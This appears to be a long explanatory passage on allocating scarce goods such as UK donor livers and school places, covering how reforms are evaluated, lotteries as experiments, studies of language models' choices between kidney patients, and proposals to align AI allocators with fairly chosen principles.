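In the scheme's first two years, far fewer patients died or became too ill than before. Among those who joined from 2021/22 onwards, 5% to 7% died or became too ill within six months of registering, compared with 8% or 9% before the scheme. Within two years of registering, however, the share was almost as high as before the scheme. One likely reason is that about a quarter of recent patients are still waiting after a year, compared with 14% to 19% before, and they remain at risk.

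Other things changed besides the score. During the first wave of COVID-19, from late March to early July 2020, NHSBT stopped reserving livers for the patient with the highest score and let transplant centres choose among their urgent patients. Four centres temporarily stopped adult transplants the following winter, and centres suspended non-urgent patients from the list until April 2021. NHSBT changed the score itself in 2022 and 2023. In September 2019, it also accidentally introduced an untested change that affected which patients the software listed for offers, and removed it eight days later.

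The supply of livers fell too. In the year before the scheme, NHSBT offered 962 livers from donors who had died of brain injuries. Over the next seven and a half years, it offered an average of about 820 a year, while new registrations stayed at almost 1,170 a year. Fewer livers for the same number of patients would lead to more deaths under any rule, so the recent figures may understate what the score achieves.

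The early figures could overstate the new rule's benefit, because the share of patients who got a transplant within a year was already rising before 2018. But deaths had not fallen during that rise, which makes it more likely that the new rule helped. It is much harder to tell whether the rule still saves lives compared with the old one.

A comparison group that the reform didn't affect would help. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped may not provide one, even though doctors at each centre still choose who gets them, because the same patients wait for both kinds of liver. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some patients whom the score disadvantages, because doctors can use them to make up for that disadvantage. The reform may therefore also have changed who gets these livers.

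Future comparisons will face the same difficulty, because donation has fallen sharply in 2026 and a technique for assessing livers before removal may make more of them usable. According to NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* (2026), all ten British teams that retrieve abdominal organs are expected to offer the technique by 2027.

### Deaths as a share of what?

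Even a count of deaths depends on how it is measured. Germany belongs to Eurotransplant, an organ-sharing network that began ranking liver patients by MELD score, which put the sickest first. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* cites figures for the network in which one-year mortality on the waiting list fell from 20% in 2002–2005 to 10% in 2007.

*The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* covers a longer period in Germany and finds that total deaths were stable, while deaths per transplant rose. It argues against measuring deaths relative to the time patients spend on the list, because German doctors had stopped listing many healthier patients. If ten of 100 listed patients die in a year, the rate is 10%. If doctors then stop listing 50 people who were in no danger, the same ten deaths give a rate of 20%.

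Counting total deaths avoids this problem but doesn't account for supply. Deaths per transplant rise when donors become scarce, even if the rule works as well as before. Operators of AI allocators should therefore choose the measure before the rule changes, so that they can't pick whichever one looks best afterwards.

### Simulating the other rule

A simulation can compare rules on the same patients and the same organs, so a pandemic or a shortage can't explain any difference in results. Allen and colleagues describe the simulation that led NHSBT to choose the benefit score. They tested rankings by need, utility and benefit on patients whose records weren't used to build the survival models, and compared the results with what actually happened.

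The simulation's weak point is that when it gives a liver to someone who never received one, it has to predict how long that person would have lived with it. If the prediction comes from the models behind the score, the score has an unfair advantage, because it picks the patients who benefit most according to those models. An error in the models would then affect both the choice of patients and the estimate of how well they did. Simulations supported the liver scheme, but it still started with the fault that put cancer patients at a disadvantage.

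Simulations are more reliable for working out who gets what. With New York's school lists and lottery numbers, a computer can determine which place each pupil would get under another rule, as long as families submit the same lists. It can't calculate how much the pupils would learn there.

### Comparing people near a cut-off

If an exam school admits everyone who scores at least 80, pupils who scored 80 and 79 are probably similar, but only the first group gets in. A difference in their later results is therefore good evidence of the school's effect. This method suits questions like the one in *Choice and Consequence*, which assesses whether Chicago's exam schools are mismatched with their pupils. The method works only if nobody can arrange for a particular child to reach the cutoff and nothing else changes at 80. It also reveals little about a child who scored 60, who might benefit much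 more or much less from the school.

One could compare liver patients in the same way, by following those who narrowly came first for a liver and those who narrowly came second. But the runner-up may be offered another liver the following week, so the comparison would mostly measure the effect of a short delay. Coming first also doesn't guarantee a transplant. Patients who received offers by name had a median of two offers, and one had 34.

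Comparing patients who accept an organ with those who decline it is less reliable. Taylor, Allen and colleagues report in *Survival advantage for patients accepting the offer of a circulatory death liver* that patients who accepted circulatory death livers lived longer than those who declined them. Doctors advise patients on whether to accept, so the two groups may differ in ways that also affect survival.

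### Lotteries as experiments

A lottery removes this doubt because chance decides who gets the good. Winners and losers who had the same chance of winning should be alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded, so the losers show how the winners would have fared without the good.

It is important to compare only people who had the same chance. Suppose a school gives priority to poorer children, who tend to have lower test scores, and that attending it raises anyone's score by ten points. Everyone who gets an offer accepts it:

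| Pupils | Chance of an offer | Average score with an offer | Average score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 without priority | 20% | 80 (20 pupils) | 70 (80 pupils) |
| 100 with priority | 80% | 60 (80 pupils) | 50 (20 pupils) |
| All 200 | – | 64 | 66 |

When all 200 pupils are compared together, the school seems to lower scores by two points, but comparing pupils within each group, where everyone had the same chance of a place, shows the true gain of ten points.

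In a real district, few families have the same priorities and submit the same list. *Research Design Meets Market Design* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues, 2017) shows that researchers can instead compare pupils who had the same chance of a place, even if their lists differed. Suppose three children apply to a school with one seat, and a fourth joins them after losing a place elsewhere to someone with higher priority. If none of the four has priority at the school, each has a one-in-four chance of the seat, so researchers can compare them even though the fourth child's list was different.

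They applied this to charter schools in Denver, which are publicly funded but run more independently than other public schools. Denver assigns most places by deferred acceptance with a single lottery number per pupil. The researchers reran each year's assignment a million times with new lottery numbers and recorded how often each type of pupil got a charter place. Of about 10,200 charter applicants, almost 3,500 had a chance above zero but below one. Even schools with spare seats provided evidence. One charter school made only 112 offers for its 147 seats, but chance affected whether 119 of its applicants got an offer, because many had ranked fuller schools above it.

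Not everyone with an offer went to a charter school, and many without one got in later by applying directly, so an offer raised the share who attended by about 40 percentage points. To find the effect of attending, researchers divide the effect of the offer by this increase. For example, if offers raised average scores by four points, attending would have raised them by 4 ÷ 0.4, or ten points, for the pupils whose attendance depended on the offer. This assumes that an offer affects scores only by changing whether a pupil attends a charter school.

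Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues estimate that attending a charter school raised maths scores by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the district's scores to about the 66th percentile. Reading scores rose by about 0.17 standard deviations. When they ignored pupils' different chances of an offer, they estimated a maths gain of only 0.23, which misses almost half of the effect.

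The lottery measures the effect of a place on pupils whose admission was uncertain. It gives no direct evidence about pupils who were sure to get in or sure to be refused. It also doesn't show what would happen if the district changed the rule for everyone, since that could change which pupils are in class together.

Deferred acceptance, the Boston mechanism and top trading cycles all produce such experiments if they break ties by lottery. Some English towns use deferred acceptance but break ties by distance, so two children with the same list and priorities can have different chances because one lives closer, and families who live closer may differ in other ways too. An auditor could check either kind of assignment equally well, but a lottery gives researchers much better evidence of how the places affected the children.

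The liver scheme already contains a lottery that NHSBT could use in this way. Outside the first wave of COVID-19, its random draw sent 491 of 4,910 livers to the separate list for less common conditions. Each time, whoever would have come first on the main list missed the first offer by chance. NHSBT could compare these patients with those who came first for the other 4,419 livers. Many of the patients who missed an offer would soon come first again, so the comparison would mainly show how much a delay harms patients with high scores.

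Jain and colleagues defend a partial lottery near the cut-off as fairer. Such a lottery would also provide data on people whom a model would otherwise always reject, and an institution could use their outcomes to correct the model. An institution that always follows the model's ranking avoids the small expected loss from the lottery, but it may never learn that the ranking is wrong.

### Which result should count

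Better data can show how a rule affects deaths, waiting times or test scores, but people still have to decide how much each of these matters. The patient organisations that wanted the liver score to include quality of life accepted that fewer people had died while waiting, but PSC Support records that some patients on the list reported suicidal thoughts. Even if a perfect experiment measured both effects of the scheme, people would still have to decide how many months of misery should count as much as one death.

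Some effects don't appear in the survival figures. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Flight Costs* (2025) responds to concern that more livers have travelled by air since the scheme began. The advisory group can count the flights and add up their cost, but it can't calculate how much longer patients would have to live for the flights to be worthwhile.

NHSBT recently faced a similar choice over waiting times for hearts. British children used to rank behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or older, and they waited five times as long as adults did. On 2 December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, NHSBT announced that it would give children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Its records could show how long each group waited, but not how much longer an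 adult should wait so that a child can go first.

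## What language models do when asked to allocate

Someone who has to weigh an adult's wait against a child's could ask a general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation announced in 2024 that it was working on using such models in organ allocation. A language model can take in facts that formulas leave out. But like other learned models, it follows no written rule, so researchers have to infer one from its choices.

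### Two patients and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce compare the choices of nine language models with those of people in earlier studies. Their main test consists of 14 choices between two patients. In nine of these, the patients differ in one respect (age, drinks per day or number of dependants), and in the other five they differ in two or three. The researchers put all 14 choices to each model 60 times, keeping the order that the human participants had seen. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two of DeepSeek, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Developers have since released much stronger ones.

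Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people also chose the patient with more dependants, as did GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models when nothing else differed. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer, in 65%, 82% and 92% of its answers to the three relevant questions. But all three questions listed that patient first. When the researchers reversed the order, Claude switched patients in five of the 14 choices, all among the seven where the number of dependants differed. Its answers may therefore reflect the order of the patients more than any consistent view about dependants.

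People's answers also varied much more than any model's. On average, 17.3% of people chose against the majority, while models departed from their own most common answer between 0.2% of the time (Llama 3.3) and 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). A model with a low percentage answered consistently but didn't necessarily agree with people.

The researchers consider this a flaw, because a model that always gives one answer hides reasonable disagreement. By the procedural standard, though, treating identical cases alike is a virtue. Suppose 60% of people would choose patient A and 40% patient B. A model that always chooses A matches a randomly selected person's choice 60% of the time. A model that copies the split, choosing A 60% of the time, matches it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and decides identical cases differently. Showing the split to whoever makes the decision, as the researchers also recommend,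 is a better way to represent the disagreement.

### Weighing several facts

The researchers also used the eight imaginary patients from the study by Freedman and colleagues, who differ in age, drinking and general health. Every model agreed with people about which two patients ranked highest and which two lowest, but many models put light drinking ahead of youth, whereas people did the reverse. Regardless of the other differences between patients, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger one, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People usually chose the younger patient too, but made exceptions, for example when that patient drank heavily and had had cancer.

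In another set of choices, the models agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect, but often disagreed when each patient had some advantage. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they would work after the transplant, and less weight to waiting time and obesity.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and why. Ten used thresholds or other uneven scales. Some cared whether a patient had dependants, but not how many. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Many ignored small differences. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of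 their judgements. On the two comparisons that everyone saw, they split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

People also use shortcuts, so a model that follows a simple rule doesn't necessarily reason differently from them. But people can give different reasons for the same choice. Some interviewees counted past drinking against a patient because it might predict poor care of the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. A committee would need to know which reason it was adopting, since the first is weaker if the patient has stopped drinking. A model trained only on people's choices can't learn this distinction unless the choices reveal it.

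Penn State's article on *Who Gets the Kidney?* describes the human participants as people with no specified medical training, so the study doesn't show whether the models would agree with transplant doctors. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) nevertheless described the models' decisions as less nuanced than those of human doctors.

### When models choose a lottery

When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the 14 choices, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though far less than people did. Replacing the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

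A newer test by three of the same researchers found almost the opposite. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini. They ran seven of these both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 versions in all. The model could give a kidney to a patient who had never harmed their own health, give it to one who had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs but had since stopped, or decide at random.

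| | Gave the kidney to the patient with no harmful past |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

Most models chose the lottery nearly every time. In a related test, they rated the responsibility of patients with a harmful past for their behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, almost exactly the same as people did (4.42). But they rated deciding on that basis as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient with no harmful past, and GPT-5.4 mini chose the patient with a harmful past in about 20% of trials, which only 3.2% of people did.

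Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the scenario, in which the two patients were medically alike and differed only in a way that most models would not act on. Rewording the lottery as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" didn't change the result. Most of the models were also newer, which may be part of the explanation. Claude Haiku's results without extended reasoning support the researchers' view. It chose the lottery in every kidney and lung cancer trial, but gave a hip replacement to the non-smoker in 85% of trials. In the hip scenario, smoking made recovery from surgery harder, so it was a reason to expect a worse result as well as a possible fault. Few other models showed such a shift.

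A lottery between two medically similar patients is easy to defend by the procedural standard, provided the draw is random. *Who Gets the Kidney?* cites research on games such as rock-paper-scissors which found that language models are poor at making random choices. A hospital that follows a model's advice to draw lots should therefore use a public source of random numbers rather than ask the model to pick.

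### Changes that should not matter

A fair procedure shouldn't depend on the order in which patients are entered. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same preference in all 14 choices when the researchers reordered the questions, swapped the patients or removed the record of earlier answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preference in six of the 14 when the questions were reordered. In the test with eight imaginary patients, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when they could see their earlier answers, but reversed that order when they couldn't.

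One check varied the models' randomness setting. At the usual setting, GPT-4o always chose the patient who drank less. At both a lower and a higher setting, it always chose the one who drank more, and several other models did the same. It is hard to see why raising and lowering the randomness would both reverse a unanimous choice, so someone may have mixed up the two patients in the data.

Murray and colleagues used records of real American kidney donors and candidates. They first asked three models whether a kidney suited a candidate. The correct answer was yes if the blood types were compatible, the heights were less than 12.5 cm apart and the weights less than 15 kg apart. The models gave the right answer this often:

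| What the prompt included | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria or examples | 78% | 69% | 72% |
| The three criteria | 80% | 88% | 84% |
| The criteria and four examples | 87% | 75% | 85% |

Given only the criteria, Claude never approved an unsuitable match but missed half of the suitable ones. Newer models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use any language model for a step that a few lines of code could do perfectly with the same criteria.

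The models then had to choose one of 15 suitable candidates for each of 20 kidneys. When the researchers left out height, weight and blood type, Claude and GPT-4o chose disproportionately many women, and Gemini chose disproportionately many men. With those facts included, the choices were closer to proportional. Twenty kidneys are too few to establish a stable bias, and two ethnic groups had only one candidate each. Some rankings had a sensible medical explanation. For one kidney, all three models ranked the two candidates with blood type AB last, and people with that blood type have more chances of a match.

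A model's choice might also depend on who is named as the decision-maker. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 208 dilemmas about rare diseases. When one of the two options represented justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, mostly as equal distribution rather than priority for those in greatest need. Their choices varied strongly with whether a committee, a medical team or an individual was deciding.

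Both findings are open to other explanations. The definition of equal distribution includes whether an expensive therapy takes too large a share of the budget, so the models may have been responding to cost. Zhao and colleagues also did not change the decision-maker while keeping the rest of the case the same. In their closer analysis of GPT models, 324 of the 357 answers to cases involving justice were for cases with a committee. Committees in these cases mostly faced different problems from individuals, which could explain much of the difference.

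### The question chooses the criterion

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, varied the question while keeping the division the same. Each model took the part of one of four people sharing ten items, and the researchers compared its answers with those of 150 human participants. Suppose the items are worth $236 to you in total and you receive $73 worth. Your share is proportional because it is at least a quarter of the total ($59). But if someone else's items are worth $90 to you, you would rather have theirs, so the division isn't envy-free.

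Some participants had to say whether their share was acceptable. Others could keep it or swap with someone else, and the researchers counted keeping it as judging it fair:

| | Found the share acceptable | Kept the share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |

GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the study, changed its answers least of these four, and people changed theirs most. People may still have been consistent, since someone can find a share acceptable and want a better one. The result shows that matching people's answers can conflict with giving the same answer however the question is asked.

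Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models, using another language model to label the criterion behind each answer. When a model saw only its own share, it usually checked whether the share was proportional. When it could swap, it mostly considered its own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. When it had to judge whether its share was acceptable and could see how the others valued theirs, it usually applied envy-freeness. So whoever writes the question influences which idea of fairness the model uses, perhaps without realising it.

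Overall, the models gave the same answer as the matching human participant 55% to 67% of the time. Phi-4, a small model, had the highest rate, and GPT-5.6 Terra's was 61%. People accepted divisions that met only looser standards of fairness about half the time, but the most advanced models rejected nearly all of them. A model negotiating for someone could therefore turn down a share that the person would have taken. The models were judging their own shares, so these results are weaker evidence of how they would divide goods among others.

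### Training on human choices

Developers can try to make a model's choices more like people's by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports such an attempt with four small open models. The data came from 132 people who had each made 40 choices. The models trained on the first 30 from each person, or 3,960 in all, and then predicted the last ten.

The best of them, Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, improved from 58% to 77% correct. When people could also flip a coin, it improved from 45% to 66%. A decision tree, a much simpler model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% without the coin-flip option and 64% with it, using the same data. A hospital that wanted to predict such choices from three facts about each patient could use the tree, whose rule everyone could read.

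Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Part of this error may be unavoidable, because the models' input described the patients but apparently didn't identify who was answering. The models therefore couldn't distinguish a hesitant person from a decisive one faced with the same patients.

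Han and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning. Phi-4 then matched people better on some questions, but only because it gave the most common human answer whether or not the division was fair. Gemma 3 became much less accurate on the questions about swapping.

### Agreement is not acceptance

Even a model that always matched the majority would have shown only that it could predict survey answers. The respondents weren't competing for the kidney, and nobody asked them to accept a decision that went against them. Their choices also may not show what they considered fair. In the test by Hosseini and colleagues, about two-thirds of people gave the kidney to the patient with no harmful past, but when asked whether deciding that way was unfair, their average answer was close to the middle of the scale. Some of them might have accepted a lottery just as readily, but they weren't asked. Of the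 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 17 wanted AI used cautiously and with significant human oversight, so they might object to a model deciding alone even if it chose the same patient they did.

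## Should alignment aim at a fair procedure?

A developer who trains a model on people's choices still has to decide whose choices to use and what to do when they conflict. Some philosophers and AI researchers see this as the central problem of alignment. They argue that because people will keep disagreeing about values, an AI system should follow principles that people have chosen through a fair process, rather than whatever measure of good results its developers believe to be correct.

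This view concerns how people choose an allocator's principles and leaves open which ones they choose. A transplant service could hold a fair vote and choose a queue, a lottery or software that maximises years of life. An outcome target is acceptable on this view if the people affected chose it fairly. A fair choice would also answer Hitzig's complaint that designers can bring a theory of justice into policy without anyone having chosen it.

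### Three ways to find fair principles

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives two reasons not to look for the one true moral theory. Every existing theory has implausible implications in some cases or leaves too much unsettled. Even someone who had found the true theory couldn't convince everybody else with evidence and argument, so building it into powerful AI would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel also warns that the technology may favour some values over others. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This resembles utilitarianism, so developers may find it easier to build in an outcome target than respect for rights.

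Gabriel suggests three ways to find principles that people could regard as fair. One is to look for principles that people with different worldviews already support, each for their own reasons. His main candidate is human rights. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, give little guidance on who should get an organ. A right to health care is more relevant but has less support, and both Ruth and Omar, the two patients who need the same liver, would have that right. Published AI ethics codes don't help much more. Gabriel cites a review of 84 codes, which found that they converge on five principles, including justice and fairness. He points out that people who agree on fairness may still disagree about whether it concerns only the process or also who ends up with what.

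Another way is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's thought experiment in which they don't know their position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they might want AI to benefit the worst-off most. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this in five studies with 2,508 participants in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). Participants who didn't know their position more often chose principles that favour the worst-off, and more often stood by them on reflection, than those who did. They also thought more about fairness, which explained the difference better than their politics or attitude to risk. As with Ruth and Omar, people could still disagree about who is worst off.

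The remaining way is to combine people's views, for example by voting. Gabriel notes that a vote can give principles a legitimacy they would otherwise lack, because people have actually endorsed them. But majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose three equally large groups rank three rules for allocating livers:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greatest need | Greatest benefit | Lottery |
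| 2 | Greatest benefit | Lottery | Greatest need |
| 3 | Lottery | Greatest need | Greatest benefit |

Two-thirds of the voters prefer need to benefit, two-thirds prefer benefit to a lottery, and two-thirds prefer a lottery to need, so the winner depends on the order of the votes. If the first vote is between need and benefit, need wins but then loses to the lottery. If the first vote is between benefit and the lottery, benefit wins but then loses to need. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that problems of this kind affect every method of combining rankings that meets a few mild conditions.

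### Agreed norms instead of preferences

Developers often treat human values as preferences that a system should satisfy, adding them up when there are several people. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that the total may not reflect people's welfare or what they could accept, and that people may gain by misreporting what they want. They add that developers tend to confuse what a person wants overall with what that person thinks a particular system should do. For example, a woman may want her brother to get the next kidney and still think the allocation software should ignore that he is her brother.

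Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms for its role, and they think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. An AI assistant that helps a family apply to schools should take the family's side, while the software that assigns the places should be impartial.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticise two other popular targets: following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They consider both incomplete because neither gives enough guidance to a system that affects several parties. Giving the liver to Ruth, for example, helps her and harms Omar. They also think these targets have the wrong kind of justification, because people affected by an AI system are owed reasons for what it does, and in a diverse society those people hold different values. If software follows a hospital's intentions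 perfectly, Omar learns only that the hospital intended someone else to get the liver. Gabriel and Keeling therefore propose aligning AI with principles that result from fair processes.

Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that common training methods don't meet this standard. They distinguish two good reasons to accept a decision you disagree with. You may think that whoever made it is more likely to be right than you are, as with a surgeon, or that it came from a legitimate process, as with an election. On controversial moral questions, they argue, developers provide neither reason, whether they collect moral judgements from the public, train a model on people's ratings of its answers, or give it a written list of principles. Contributing judgements gives people some input, but not authority over the result.

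Even fairly chosen principles need interpretation. If a hospital's principles are to help urgent patients and to maximise benefit, one favours Ruth and the other Omar. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites evidence that principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the comparisons that people label to train models. Razeghi warns that an audit can miss failures in how a model handles these cases unless it examines the responses the model gives in actual use. An auditor who knows that a hospital chose its principles fairly therefore still has to examine the software's decisions.

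### Approximating an agreement

Nobody can bring everyone affected together to negotiate each decision. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach under ideal conditions, with more effort when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. A system could apply an existing rule to routine cases and simulate a negotiation in unusual ones. For an entirely new case, it could ask the people affected to negotiate.

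One way to measure the value of an agreement is to multiply together what each person gains from it, compared with having no agreement:

mutual benefit = gain of person 1 × gain of person 2 × … × gain of person *N*.

The system should choose the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the resources the method uses, such as computing time or the effort of asking people what they want.

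Levine and colleagues tested a simple version on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a research partner's protected file when the partner is out of reach. Following the usual rule was right in half of the cases, while in the other half breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules did well on the first half and poorly on the second. Models that simulated a negotiation got almost everything right but wrote the longest answers. Models that first chose between the two methods were in between on both accuracy and length. But Levine and colleagues labelled the right answers themselves, by the standard of mutual benefit, so the experiment shows that models can apply the theory but doesn't test whether the theory is correct.

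The theory is most attractive when everybody can gain. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where all the neighbours have agreed to a New Year's Eve party. Enforcing the ban would help no one, so an exception makes sense. But when organs are scarce, making an exception for one patient takes an organ from another.

The formula also gives an odd result for a single organ. Ruth would gain 7.5 years from the liver and Omar 27. If either gets it outright, the other gains nothing and the product is zero. Only a lottery gives both an expected gain. If Ruth's chance is *p*, the product is 7.5*p* × 27(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half, so the formula favors a coin toss. It would do the same if Ruth stood to gain a week and Omar 40 years.

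### An equal voice

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* defines procedural fairness for a group that repeatedly picks one of several options, where each pick affects every member. Each of the *N* members controls 1/*N* of the probability and must put all of it on their favourite option, or divide it among their favourites if several are tied. A way of choosing is fair if its probabilities can result from every member following this rule.

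Suppose three villages share a mobile clinic that can visit one of two sites each day. Two villages can reach only the first site, and the third can reach only the second:

| Goal | Days at first site | Days at second site | Share of probability that matches an equal voice | Share of the greatest possible total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | 67% | 33% | 100% | 83% |
| Equal results | 50% | 50% | 83% | 75% |
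| Greatest total | 100% | 0% | 67% | 100% |

The study proves that some situations force a choice between these goals. It also simulated 7,776 cases, with two to ten members and two to ten options, to measure how much an equal voice usually reduces the total reward. Equal voice achieved 97% of the greatest possible total reward on average, and its results were almost as equal as possible. Aiming for the greatest total scored only 78% on equal voice. Another test used 50 people's real rankings of four options, with values the researchers assigned to each rank. There, equal voice achieved 90% of the greatest total, while aiming for the greatest total scored 38% on equal voice.

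These losses would probably be larger for kidneys or livers, because one patient may gain weeks from an organ and another decades. The simulations drew everyone's rewards from the same range, so most members had similar amounts at stake. If Ruth and Omar each assign their half of the probability to themselves, a coin toss again decides who gets the liver. The expected gain is 17.25 years, or 64% of the 27 years Omar would gain.

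An equal voice can also be wasteful because it ignores second choices. In one of the study's examples, the first member values two options at 1 and 0.99, and the second values them at 0 and 1. Always picking the second option would give a total of 1.99. An equal voice means picking each option half the time, for an average total of about 1.5, because the first member slightly prefers the first option. The study accepts such losses because it treats having one's favourite represented as valuable in itself. That may be reasonable for two children who both want the front seat of a car, but it is harder to defend when the second member's life depends on the choice.

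### Four conditions for rationing care

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin proposed a less mathematical standard for health care, called accountability for reasonableness. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, its premise is that people can agree on fair processes more easily than on principles. Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, sets out its four conditions, which have fairly clear counterparts for an AI allocator:

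| Condition | When people ration care | When an AI allocator does |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The public can see the decisions and the reasons for them | The operator publishes the rule or target, the reasons for it, and how it applies to each patient |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant | The operator can justify each input, and its effect, to the patients who lose out |
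| Appeal | People can challenge decisions, and policies can change in the light of new evidence | Patients can correct errors and can also contest the model itself |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other conditions hold | An outside body can inspect the system and order changes |

The UK liver scheme only partly met these conditions, since patients had no clear account of the calculation and couldn't appeal. But doctors don't necessarily do better. *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit* cites two earlier studies that found shortcomings in publicity and appeals in intensive care units.

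Relevance is the hardest condition for a learned model to meet. Heinrichs explains that a model can treat groups differently even if it never receives the information that fair-minded people would want it to ignore, because other facts act as proxies for that information. NarxCare, an American system for detecting the misuse of prescription drugs, flagged people who travelled far or saw several doctors. When doctors began consulting it before prescribing painkillers, it disadvantaged people who live far from specialists.

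Written rules can have the same problem. Heinrichs describes an American kidney policy that aimed for the most years of life per organ, adjusted for quality of life. Close tissue matches help a kidney last, and most donors were white, so patients of colour received fewer transplants. Few people would call tissue type an irrelevant reason. A later policy gave it less weight, which made access more equal but reduced the expected benefit.

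Heinrichs also reports Alex Friedman's objection that reasonable people will disagree about which reasons are relevant. For example, someone who counts years of life will consider age relevant, while someone who counts lives may not. Even people who agree on the relevant reasons can dispute how much each should count, such as how to weigh need against benefit.

Heinrichs wants to keep the four conditions but also measure how a rule affects different groups, which AI tools may help with. For the kidney policy, such measurements would have shown the unequal access and what would be lost by reducing it.

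Research on rationing rarely evaluates both the process and its consequences. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* found that 11 of 16 studies evaluated only the process, two evaluated only its consequences, and three evaluated both. Most of this research therefore can't show whether fairer processes led to better care.

### Why not toss a coin?

The philosopher David Estlund objects that fairness alone can't explain why we value democratic decisions. If a hospital's staff disagree about whether to treat patients in order of urgency or alphabetically, a coin toss is fair to both sides. If that seems a bad way to decide, we must want more than fairness from the process.

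One reply is that a vote, unlike a coin toss, depends on what people think. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. Schuster and Kilov discuss this reasoning and doubt that it applies to controversial moral questions. When two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can settle it, but no such test exists for whether Ruth or Omar should get the liver.

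Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that part of democracy's value comes from applying intelligence to the question of what to do. On this view, a process must be fair and reasonably good at finding right answers. Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, tries to do without a separate standard for right answers. For her, a democratic decision is legitimate if the process was fair both politically and in how it dealt with knowledge. A coin toss would presumably fail her test because it doesn't use what anyone knows.

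A lottery can also take reasons into account by giving stronger claims better chances, as in Broome's theory, which *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies to alignment. If strength depended only on years gained, Ruth would have a 22% chance of getting the liver and Omar 78%. If it depended on urgency, Ruth would have the better chance. This answers Estlund's objection, but somebody has to decide what makes a claim strong, which is much of what people disagreed about.

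### When a fair process gives a terrible result

Suppose 90 of 100 liver patients have a common disease and ten have a rare one. All of them vote, and the majority reserves every liver for people with the common disease. Everyone had one vote, yet ten people will die without having had a chance of a liver. Someone who thinks that only a fair process matters, as in Rawls's pure procedural justice, has no independent standard for calling this result wrong.

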